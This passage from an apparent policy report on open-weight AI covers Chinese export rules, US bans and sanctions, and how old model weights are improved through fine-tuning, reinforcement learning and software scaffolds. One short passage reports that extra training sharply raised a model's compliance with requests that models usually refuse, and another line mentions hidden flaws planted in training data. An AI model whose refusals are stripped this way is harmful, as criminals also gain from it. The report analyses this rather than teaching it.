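| Moonshot publishes the weights of a new model with 3 trillion parameters | Automatic licence | Ministry's statement on open release |
| Moonshot sends that model's unpublished weights to a customer abroad | Ordinary licence | Ministry's statement on overseas deployment |
| Moonshot gives a foreign partner K3's unpublished training code | Licence needed, possibly automatic for joint research | Inference: the code isn't public |
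| Customers abroad use a Moonshot model through its servers in China | No licence needed | Ministry's statement on online services |

The outcome is less certain when a Chinese developer fine-tunes a public model and wants to publish the result. Most of what the new weights contain was already available, but the exact numbers are new. The ministry's answers do not settle how much a developer must change before public technology becomes new technology. There is a strong case for treating K3.1 Pro as new, because it is K3 after much more post-training. The case is more doubtful for a light adjustment that makes K3 better at French.

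For now this makes little difference, because an open release would get an automatic licence even if it counted as new. If the ministry later stopped granting those licences, foreign users could keep K3 but might lose every improvement Moonshot makes to it, including fixes for serious flaws.

The separate agreement that large hosting companies need for K3 could also give Beijing some influence over a model that is already public. An American host that signed one would be licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which is one of the situations that require registration. The exclusion for public technology should cover at least the weights. But if the agreement also included unpublished software for running K3 faster, Moonshot would probably need a licence for that part. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, an exporter seeking an ordinary licence must get a letter of intent, which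 can take 30 business days, before serious negotiations begin, and the permit itself can take another 15.

The draft is most lenient towards access that a supplier can cut off. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through Moonshot's servers without an export licence, but giving them the same model's unpublished weights would require one. That makes sense for a government that wants to protect Chinese technology and still earn money from it, but it is less helpful to users who want independence from their supplier.

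Beijing could also act more harshly than the draft suggests. Two months before the announcement, the China specialist Graham Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government could stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". He infers from the release of models such as Kimi K3 that officials had not considered their risks unacceptable, but he thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could change their minds. Beijing has used the catalogue as a bargaining tool before. It added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, when Washington was threatening to ban TikTok from the United States unless it sold its American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

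The Manus case shows how far this power extends when a government has a company to give orders to. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and a Chinese security review led to the reversal of the deal, according to ChinaTalk. The parties could undo that deal, but nobody can undo thousands of completed model downloads by people who have no business in China.

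### American bans and threats

American proposals would limit importing, buying or using Chinese models in the United States. They differ greatly in how many people they would affect.

The narrowest measures cover government use. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, and members of Congress proposed a similar federal rule the following week. In June 2025 other members introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from China and some other countries, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. The defence authorisation act that became law that December required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. Rules like these can apply to weights on an agency's own computers as well as to an app that sends data to China. Private companies can still use the same models for other customers.

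Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader measure in January 2025. His bill would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China, and anyone who deliberately broke the rule could have faced a long prison sentence. Downloading new weights from a Chinese server would probably have counted as importing them, but keeping a copy that was already on an American disk when the law took effect would not. The bill would therefore have restricted future models more than those Americans already had.

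The threats in 2026 were to sanction companies. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, American officials accused it of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and said they might punish Chinese developers. China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry also claimed that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

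Sanctions on a developer do not always stop people from using its models. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts what companies may supply to Z.ai, such as advanced chips, but does not forbid Americans from using its models. In October 2026 The Straits Times named Z.ai among the Chinese developers whose products were available through American cloud services such as Amazon's.

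Financial sanctions by the US Treasury would do more damage, because Americans generally may not do business with a company that the Treasury has blocked. Large American hosts of Kimi K3 could not sign or pay for the separate agreement they need, so they would have to stop offering the model or break the licence. A host of an Apache-licensed model would have a better case for continuing, because it needs no separate agreement and owes the developer nothing. It might still stop, because the penalties for misjudging what the sanctions allow are severe.

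In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a freely available program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. GitHub removed the project's code, but copies survived elsewhere, and the Treasury later clarified that Americans could still copy and discuss it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the parts of the program that nobody could change or control, because they were not anyone's property. Weights on thousands of private disks seem similar in some ways, but a developer such as Moonshot still claims rights in its weights, so a court could reach a different result.

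### What a ban can remove

None of these American measures is aimed at a private person who merely keeps a copy of a Chinese model. A government could ban private copies, but to enforce the ban it would have to find files that people can rename, encrypt and store offline. A ban on activity that others can see is much easier to enforce, because a company that sells access to K3 has to advertise it and a government contractor has to answer questions about its software.

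A ban on hosting would affect the biggest models most. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity, so many of their users depend on a hosting company. If the main cloud providers in a country removed K3, most of its users there would lose access the same day, even if hundreds of complete copies remained. A ban would have much less effect on a model that fits on a laptop, because users can run it themselves.

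Compliance would also be uneven, which would weaken open models as a check. Large companies, universities and public bodies have the money and expertise to use an old model well, but they are also the most likely to obey a ban. Criminals and anonymous enthusiasts would keep using it. If a newspaper had used a banned model to investigate the government, its publisher, insurer or cloud provider might want it to stop, whatever its journalists thought of the ban.

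A legal ban is a serious problem if the leading actor is the government that writes the rules. It could prohibit institutions on its own territory from using rival models while it continued to use better ones itself. If the leading actor is a private company, it cannot impose such a ban without a government's help. It could still enforce restrictive licences on models it had released, but it cannot restrict the use of an Apache-licensed model released by someone else.

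Users in other countries would keep more freedom. An American import ban does not apply to a hospital in Brazil that runs Hy4 on its own machines, and a Chinese export rule cannot remove the copy it already has. China's draft rule does create uncertainty for Indian businesses over future releases, overseas deployment and commercial use (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). These businesses would be worse off if they rented computing power from an American cloud company, which might apply American rules to all its customers, or if their own government copied the American ban.

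A ban is easier to reverse than the loss of the last copy. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, and people could use the program openly again because it had never stopped working. Institutions that stopped using an open model because of a ban could resume on the same terms after the ban ended, if somebody had kept the weights, the licence and the software needed to run the model.

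## How much can others improve old weights by training them further?

People who keep an old model can go on training it. Several organisations have greatly improved published weights without the original developer's help. Most of the gains are in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. General knowledge has improved much less.

### Ways to train a finished model further

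*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives those answers a higher probability, one token at a time. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large run at the American company Nous Research. The team assembled about 5 million examples containing 19 billion tokens and trained their biggest model on 56 billion tokens, so it went through the examples about three times. This took 71,616 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, or just over two weeks on the 192 chips they had.

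Full fine-tuning changes every weight and needs several times as much memory as running the model. *Low-rank adapters*, often called LoRA, avoid most of this extra cost by leaving the original weights alone. Take one of the model's matrices, W, with d rows and k columns. The trainer adds two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and uses this sum in place of W:

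W′ = W + BA

Only A and B change during training. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, contains 16,384-by-16,384 matrices, each with about 268 million weights. With r = 16, an adapter for one of these matrices has 16 × (16,384 + 16,384) = 524,288 weights, or about 0.2% of the matrix's total. The small r also limits what the adapter can change. An adapter this small is usually enough for a new style or a narrow skill, but it is a poor way to add a lot of knowledge. Training it still requires hardware that can hold the whole model.

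*Reinforcement learning* needs problems and a way to check the answers, but no worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect did this with 16 attempts at each of 256 problems per training step. The algorithm subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each attempt's score. If four attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

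The problems therefore have to be hard enough to be useful but not so hard that the model never solves them. Most of the hardware is used to generate attempts at the problems. Prime Intellect used 44 of its 60 servers for that and 16 for updating the weights.

*Continued pretraining* resumes the developer's original training method, predicting the next token in a large body of text. It can add knowledge of recent events or a specialist field, but it takes billions of tokens of good text. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team at Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that the model's errors in predicting the company's own code fell steadily with this training. But the gains were logarithmic, so each further improvement of the same size required several times more computing. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, versions with more continued pretraining also did better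 in the reinforcement learning that followed.

Outsiders often prefer to start from a *base checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved after pretraining but before the developer trained it to behave like an assistant. This leaves them fewer habits from the developer's training to undo. Developers do not always publish a base checkpoint, but Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes those of models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai in a comparison. Outsiders can also start from a finished assistant, as Nvidia did with Llama.

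### What Llama 3.1 405B gained in a year

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how Nvidia turned the assistant version into a new model, Llama Nemotron Ultra. Nvidia first removed or shrank parts of the network, reducing it from 405 to 253 billion parameters, then trained it on another 153 billion tokens to recover lost performance. It then fine-tuned the model on examples of step-by-step reasoning, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1, and finished with reinforcement learning, mainly on science problems.

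The main reinforcement learning run took about 140,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 0.5% of the roughly 30.8 million that Meta reported using to train the original model.

The table compares the starting model with two derivatives. GPQA Diamond tests difficult science questions, AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

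| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama Nemotron Ultra | Hermes 4 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 76.0 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 97.3 |

The Hermes 4 scores are from Nous Research's own tests and the rest are from Nvidia's report, so small differences between the two derivatives mean little. Both score far higher than the model they started from.

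The gain on these tests equals roughly seven months of frontier progress, judging by OpenAI's releases. Llama 3.1 405B was about level with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama Nemotron Ultra were about level with o1, released in full in December 2024. The gain would be nearer four months on science alone, because the September 2024 preview of o1 already had similar science scores, though it was much weaker at mathematics.

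Nvidia released its derivative in April 2025, nine months after Llama. By then the lag on these tests had grown from about two months to about four. It would have grown to eleven if nobody had improved the old weights. Nous Research released Hermes 4 four months later, in August 2025, but it performed at about the same level as Nvidia's model, so the lag grew to about eight months. Nous Research was a smaller company using a simpler method, so this doesn't prove that Llama had reached its limit.

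These tests also overstate the derivatives' overall improvement, because they measure the skills that the new training targeted. Nvidia's model became much better at mathematics, but its general knowledge stayed roughly the same. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 88.1% before its final training stages, compared with 88.6% for Llama. Its score for following instructions also hardly changed, at 88.9% compared with 89.2%, but its score for using software tools rose from 58.7% to 74.1%.

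The Llama case also depended on another open release, DeepSeek-R1, which came out six months after Llama 3.1. If open releases had stopped in July 2024, Nvidia could not have used R1 as a teacher. After supervised fine-tuning, Nvidia's model scored 66.4% on GPQA, below R1. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 76.0%, above R1's. An outsider could in principle have skipped the teacher and used reinforcement learning from the start, as DeepSeek did in some experiments, but that would probably have taken longer.

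Further training can change a model's behaviour as well as its scores. Teknium and colleagues wrote 166 requests that leading models often refuse and measured how often each model complied, with the scoring reversed for a few dangerous categories. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7 and Hermes 4 scored 57.1. Such training makes old weights more useful to investigators and others whose work involves topics that cautious models avoid, but also to criminals.

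### Larger efforts in 2025 and 2026

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 allows a fairer comparison between outsiders and the original developer. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model from Z.ai, which had also released its own finished version. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the differences come from what each company did afterwards.

INTELLECT-3 scored higher on all six tests that Prime Intellect ran. The margins were about 6 percentage points on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, about 8 on the programming test LiveCodeBench and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and only about 1 on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. But Z.ai's next model, GLM-4.6, which is over three times as large, beat INTELLECT-3 on five of the six tests.

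The work, including experiments, took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. That is at most about 750,000 chip-hours, or $2.25 million assuming a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. A university consortium or a medium-sized company could pay that. Scores were still rising when the run ended, so Senghaas and colleagues expected more training to raise them further.

Cursor worked with a much larger model. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, it took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, gave it continued pretraining on a data mix dominated by code and then used reinforcement learning on software tasks. The scores in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* show why the choice of test matters:

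| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The model gained 25 points on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. Cursor had trained the model in an environment that closely imitates its own product. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, the model gained either 9 points or less than 1, depending on whose score for Kimi K2.5 is right. Cursor had good commercial reasons to concentrate on its customers' work, but the CursorBench gain is weaker evidence of how much old weights can improve in general.

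On CursorBench, Composer 2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, and was slightly behind GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 was well behind even Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Cursor's training therefore improved the model by more than two months of frontier progress on this test, and probably by much more.

Cursor's *Composer 2.5* confirms that Cursor built its next version from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. The new version scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6 points above Composer 2, after training on 25 times as many artificial tasks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Its score also rose from 48 to 62 on an index for coding agents run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The best combinations of model and software from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 66 and 65. These results depend partly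 on the software around the model, but they suggest that the old weights could still be improved after one round of further training.

The second round took a lot of compute. Cursor says its additional training accounts for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, which seems the natural reading, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot had. Nvidia's main reinforcement learning run on Llama, by contrast, used about 0.5% of the compute of the original training. Perhaps only the first large improvement to old weights takes little compute compared with creating them.

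Cursor's next step was to train a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. It may have wanted to stop depending on Moonshot, or expected more improvement from a new model than from another round of training on Kimi K2.5. Either way, Cursor did not plan to rely on old weights indefinitely, despite having a lot of experience improving them.

### The dispute over the ceiling

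Reinforcement learning clearly makes models more likely to succeed on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that the starting weights could never solve. If it doesn't, every already-released model has a limit on what it can solve that more reinforcement learning cannot raise.

The usual way to test this is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

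*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using several model families and training algorithms and tests in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts per problem. The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the trained models' reasoning was "bounded by the base model".

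It may seem odd that training could make a model better and worse at the same time, so consider an invented example with 100 problems:

- The base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 90 problems and no chance on the other 10.
- The trained model has a 90% chance on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30.

With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 5 problems and the trained model solves 63. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 90 and the trained model solves 70. Training has made the model far more useful to most people, but it can no longer solve 20 problems that the base model solved occasionally.

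Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. First-attempt scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 points on logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed at every attempt.

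The two results conflict less than they seem to. In *ProRL*, the trained model gained most where the starting model was weakest. Where the starting model was already good, as on some mathematics tests, long training added little or nothing to what it could solve in many attempts. Yue and colleagues mostly studied mathematics and programming, which base models are usually trained on heavily. Reinforcement learning may therefore add new abilities in areas where the base model had little training, and mainly improve reliability where it had a lot.

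Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k scores in mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Base models do not guess uniformly, but a high score at large k may still include lucky answers. Luck is much less of a problem in programming, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, its average score and its best score over several attempts both rose on programming tasks that Cursor had kept out of training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* presents this as evidence that the model was reaching more correct solutions as well as repeating familiar ones. Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from, is much closer in size to the big models in the frozen stock than the small model in *ProRL* is. However, it scored low on Cursor's tasks before this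 training, so the result also fits the idea that new abilities appear mainly where a model was weak.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees with *ProRL* in its title. A curriculum here starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones. This could help because a model learns nothing from a problem it fails at every attempt, but practice on easier problems may let it occasionally solve the hard one, and the algorithm can build on that success. Nvidia found that a curriculum made Llama Nemotron Ultra's training more stable and its final accuracy higher, although it measured average accuracy, not pass@k.

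Even if Yue and colleagues are right, reliability matters a lot in long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of such jobs. If further training raises that to 99%, it will finish 37%. Training can therefore make the model useful for these jobs even though the base model could already do every step.

Both sides can also agree that a model may learn new methods from a stronger teacher, because Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training extends what a model can solve. After a full halt, though, the strongest open teacher would itself be an old model. Learning from it could bring weaker open models closer to its level, but would be a poor way to surpass it.

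### What outsiders cannot redo

Outsiders can repeat the last stages of training much more easily than the first. Nvidia published its training code for Llama Nemotron and a dataset of 33 million examples. Prime Intellect published its code, recipe and the environments it used to train its model. These are worth keeping alongside old weights because they would help people improve other preserved models.

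*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, from trillions of tokens of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as Nvidia used to restore its performance after shrinking it. Outsiders can add last year's news or a library of medical papers to what a model knows, but they can't easily give it broader knowledge than its developer did.

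Mistakes from pretraining are also hard to remove. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to delete or substantially change knowledge once a model has learned it. With the original data, a developer could find the texts behind a false belief, leave them out and train again. Outsiders can only train the model to answer differently, and the old belief may return when someone rephrases the question. They would have the same difficulty with a hidden flaw planted in the training data.

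Further training can damage skills that it doesn't cover. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.1% on following instructions, but a smaller derivative made by Nvidia scored 81.9% after fine-tuning on reasoning. Nvidia noticed the drop and raised the score to 89.2% with extra reinforcement learning. A developer can reduce such damage by mixing in some of the original training data, but outsiders have to find a substitute for that data. They also have to notice the damage, and Voss points out in *The Model You Cannot Fork* that developers rarely publish full records of what they tested and where the model failed.

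Missing technical details cause smaller problems. Senghaas and colleagues cite research showing that Muon, an algorithm for adjusting the weights, works best in later training if the developer also used it for pretraining. If the developer doesn't say which algorithm it used, outsiders may have to find out by trial and error, which is expensive with a trillion-parameter model.

Some design choices are very hard to change once a model has been trained. Outsiders can remove parts of a network, as Nvidia did, or add small ones. Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 new layers that predict several tokens at once, which makes the model faster. But a much larger model or a very different design usually requires repeating most of the training. Voss cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of the most expensive training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year and was on course to reach a billion dollars by early 2027.

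### Old weights as material for new models

Someone who can afford to train a new model can still build on old ones, most directly by starting from their weights, which saves the cost of the original pretraining. Old models can also generate training data for a new model with a different design. Hermes 4 and INTELLECT-3 were both trained on reasoning generated by a version of DeepSeek-R1, although neither used R1's weights.

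Old models can also do much of the routine work. Nvidia used a Qwen model to extract mathematics problems from an internet forum and a Llama model to judge whether answers were correct. Prime Intellect used small Qwen models to estimate how hard its problems were. This work would have taken people a very long time, and already-released models could still do it decades later.

Training on artificial data has limits. *Llama-Nemotron* says that supervised learning from a teacher model caps the student's performance, which is why Nvidia added reinforcement learning. Teknium and colleagues mention that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can also become narrower and less accurate. Checking the answers helps because the new model then learns only from those that pass. Checking is much harder in subjects such as history or political judgement, where no program can tell a good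 answer from a bad one.

After new open releases stop, the best teacher for old models would probably be a closed model. Anyone who could buy access to it could train an old model on its answers, so some frontier progress would still reach the old open models. But the leading actor could forbid this, limit what users can see or close their accounts, so a check that depends on training with its model's answers is weak exactly when people would need it.

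Releasing a new model built from old weights ends a halt in open-weight releases only if the model comes near the frontier of its time. A model that matches the best closed systems would end the halt even if all its weights came from a 2026 model. Composer 2.5 came close to the frontier in programming, but it would not have ended a halt because Cursor did not release its weights.

A reasonable standard for "near" is the lag that open models had before the halt. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of the best open models at four months in the first part of 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Llama Nemotron Ultra would have met the four-month standard in reasoning when it came out, though probably not in general knowledge. Hermes 4, about eight months behind, would not have met it. If someone met the standard in every area by training old weights further,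 open releases would have resumed even though Moonshot, Alibaba and the other original developers had published nothing more.

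## How much can better software and more computing time add?

Nvidia and Cursor improved old models by changing their weights. People can also leave the weights unchanged and improve the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model. This needs no training run, and anyone who can run the model can use a published scaffold.

Better software and more computing time can produce large gains. But the leading actor can use the same software scaffold with better weights, so old models may improve a lot without getting any closer to the frontier.

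### What a scaffold does

A language model takes in text and produces text. A scaffold is a program that decides what text goes in and acts on what comes out. Suppose a user asks a model why a program crashes. The scaffold sends the model the question and a list of commands it can use. If the model's reply contains one of these commands, such as one to run the program, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the next input. This continues until the model gives a final answer.

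Scaffolds can get more out of the same weights in several ways:

- *Tools* such as calculators and search engines do work that the model does badly.
- *Retrieval* adds relevant documents to the input, so a model from 2026 can answer questions about a law passed in 2028.
- *Memory* saves notes or summaries, because a model can take in only so much text at once.
- *Longer reasoning* lets the model write out more intermediate steps before it answers.
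- *Repeated attempts* give the model many tries at a problem, and a checker picks one of the answers.
- *Several copies* of the model can divide up a job or review one another's work.

Retrieval is especially useful for old models because it makes up for outdated knowledge without further training. But the model still has to make sense of the retrieved documents.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a knowledge test may be very different achievements. To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a *compute-equivalent gain*. This is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from training alone. The method has four steps:

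1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a developer would need to reach the higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools helped more on those tests than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

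Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Several needed fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some techniques added nothing to the cost of running a model, while others multiplied it by 100 or more. One programming agent had a gain of more than 10 but used about 80 times as much inference compute.

These figures are rough because the researchers worked from other people's published results and often could calculate only a minimum. A gain of 20 in arithmetic also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. The gains can't simply be multiplied together, because it was unclear how much the techniques would add when combined.

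Recent open-weight models already include some of the 2023 gains, so those gains can't be added again in full. For example, asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but developers now train models to reason this way, which already provides much of that gain.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Newer studies compare one model's scores across several scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Among models with results from at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points.

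Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model from 2024, solved between 168 and 317 of the problems, depending on the scaffold. One team submitted this model with its own scaffold on three dates and solved 198, 277 and 314. Some of these differences may come from how much effort and computing each team put in rather than from the scaffold's design.

The best of these results was only 63%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model from 2025, scored 73.2% in a scaffold where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0%. Scaffolding therefore closed much, but not all, of the gap between the two models.

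The most striking recent case is OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7% with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with another. The standard scaffold passed on only the notes the model chose to keep. The other also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

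OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the scaffold kept its reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and the standard scaffold had removed it. The increase therefore shows how much a poorly suited scaffold can lower a model's score, but it is weaker evidence that a clever scaffold could improve a model that already works under good conditions.

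Astra is a closed model, and this result comes from only one benchmark. People who run open-weight models can also keep all of the reasoning, since their own machines produce it. But they shouldn't expect a 37-point gain if their scaffold already keeps it.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect for three open-weight models, each tested in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Kimi K3's scores varied by only 1.7 points across scaffolds and GLM-5.3's by 0.9, but both models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so they had little room to improve. The scores of a weaker model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

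A new scaffold can also make a model fail at tasks it used to solve. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express the overall change as

Δ = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q

where p₀ is the original success rate, r is the share of failures that the new scaffold fixes and q is the share of successes that it spoils. Their method improved three models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba by between 1.1 and 7.9 points on two programming tests.

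DeepSeek's model started at 73.2% on one of the tests. With the new scaffold, it gained 13.0 points from tasks it had previously failed and lost 9.7 on tasks it had previously solved, for a net gain of about 3 points. A rival method fixed almost as many failures but caused more new ones, so the score fell by 4.1 points, even though the method had improved results on the tasks used to develop it.

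None of this directly measures how much an ageing open-weight model gains over the years. A good test would run a model such as Llama 3.1 405B in the best public scaffolds of 2024, 2025 and 2026, but no such study seems to exist. The three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet are perhaps the closest comparison, but that model is closed.

### When repeated attempts work

A model that solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, by the pass@k formula from the previous section.

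Somebody still has to find the correct answer among the failed attempts. As in reinforcement learning, this is much easier for proofs and programs than for, say, 50 assessments of a company's accounts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that common ways of choosing an answer without an automatic check, including a majority vote, did not always improve with more attempts.

Checkers can also accept wrong answers. If a model is right with probability p and the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability f, someone who keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer will end up with a correct one with probability

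p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to a weak model that is right 5% of the time and a strong one that is right 60% of the time, assuming the checker never rejects a correct answer.

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Weak model's final accuracy | Strong model's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 97% |
| 10% | 34% | 94% |

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the weak model ends up less accurate than the strong model on a single unchecked attempt. More attempts don't help, because they also produce more wrong answers that the checker accepts.

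In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that, on two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, less accurate models also had higher rates of wrong answers that passed. They concluded that no amount of resampling could bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When accepting a wrong answer carried a large penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

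Repeated attempts at a problem can also fail for the same reason. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on average might have a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Fifty attempts at each problem would then solve about half of them, compared with 92% if every problem had an independent 5% chance on each attempt. If the model always solved 5% of the problems and never solved the others, extra attempts would add nothing.

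Using different models doesn't necessarily avoid this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

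N votes with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model. Even at 0.53, 50 votes are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Attempts may differ more if the scaffold changes between them. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 147 software problems with its best scaffold, but 184 with at least one of the five scaffolds tested. A user with good tests could therefore run several scaffolds and keep whichever answer passes.

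### Why long tasks remain difficult

Small error rates add up over a long task. In the previous section's example, where one mistake ruined the job, a model that erred on 1% of steps finished 37% of 100-step jobs. It would almost never finish a 1,000-step job.

A scaffold can check each step and repeat those that fail. If it catches 90% of the mistakes, it cuts the error rate from about 1% per step to about 0.1%. The model will then finish about 90% of 100-step jobs but only 37% of 1,000-step jobs. This lets it do jobs ten times as long at the same success rate. But a better model that already has an error rate of 0.1% could use the same checks to do jobs another ten times as long.

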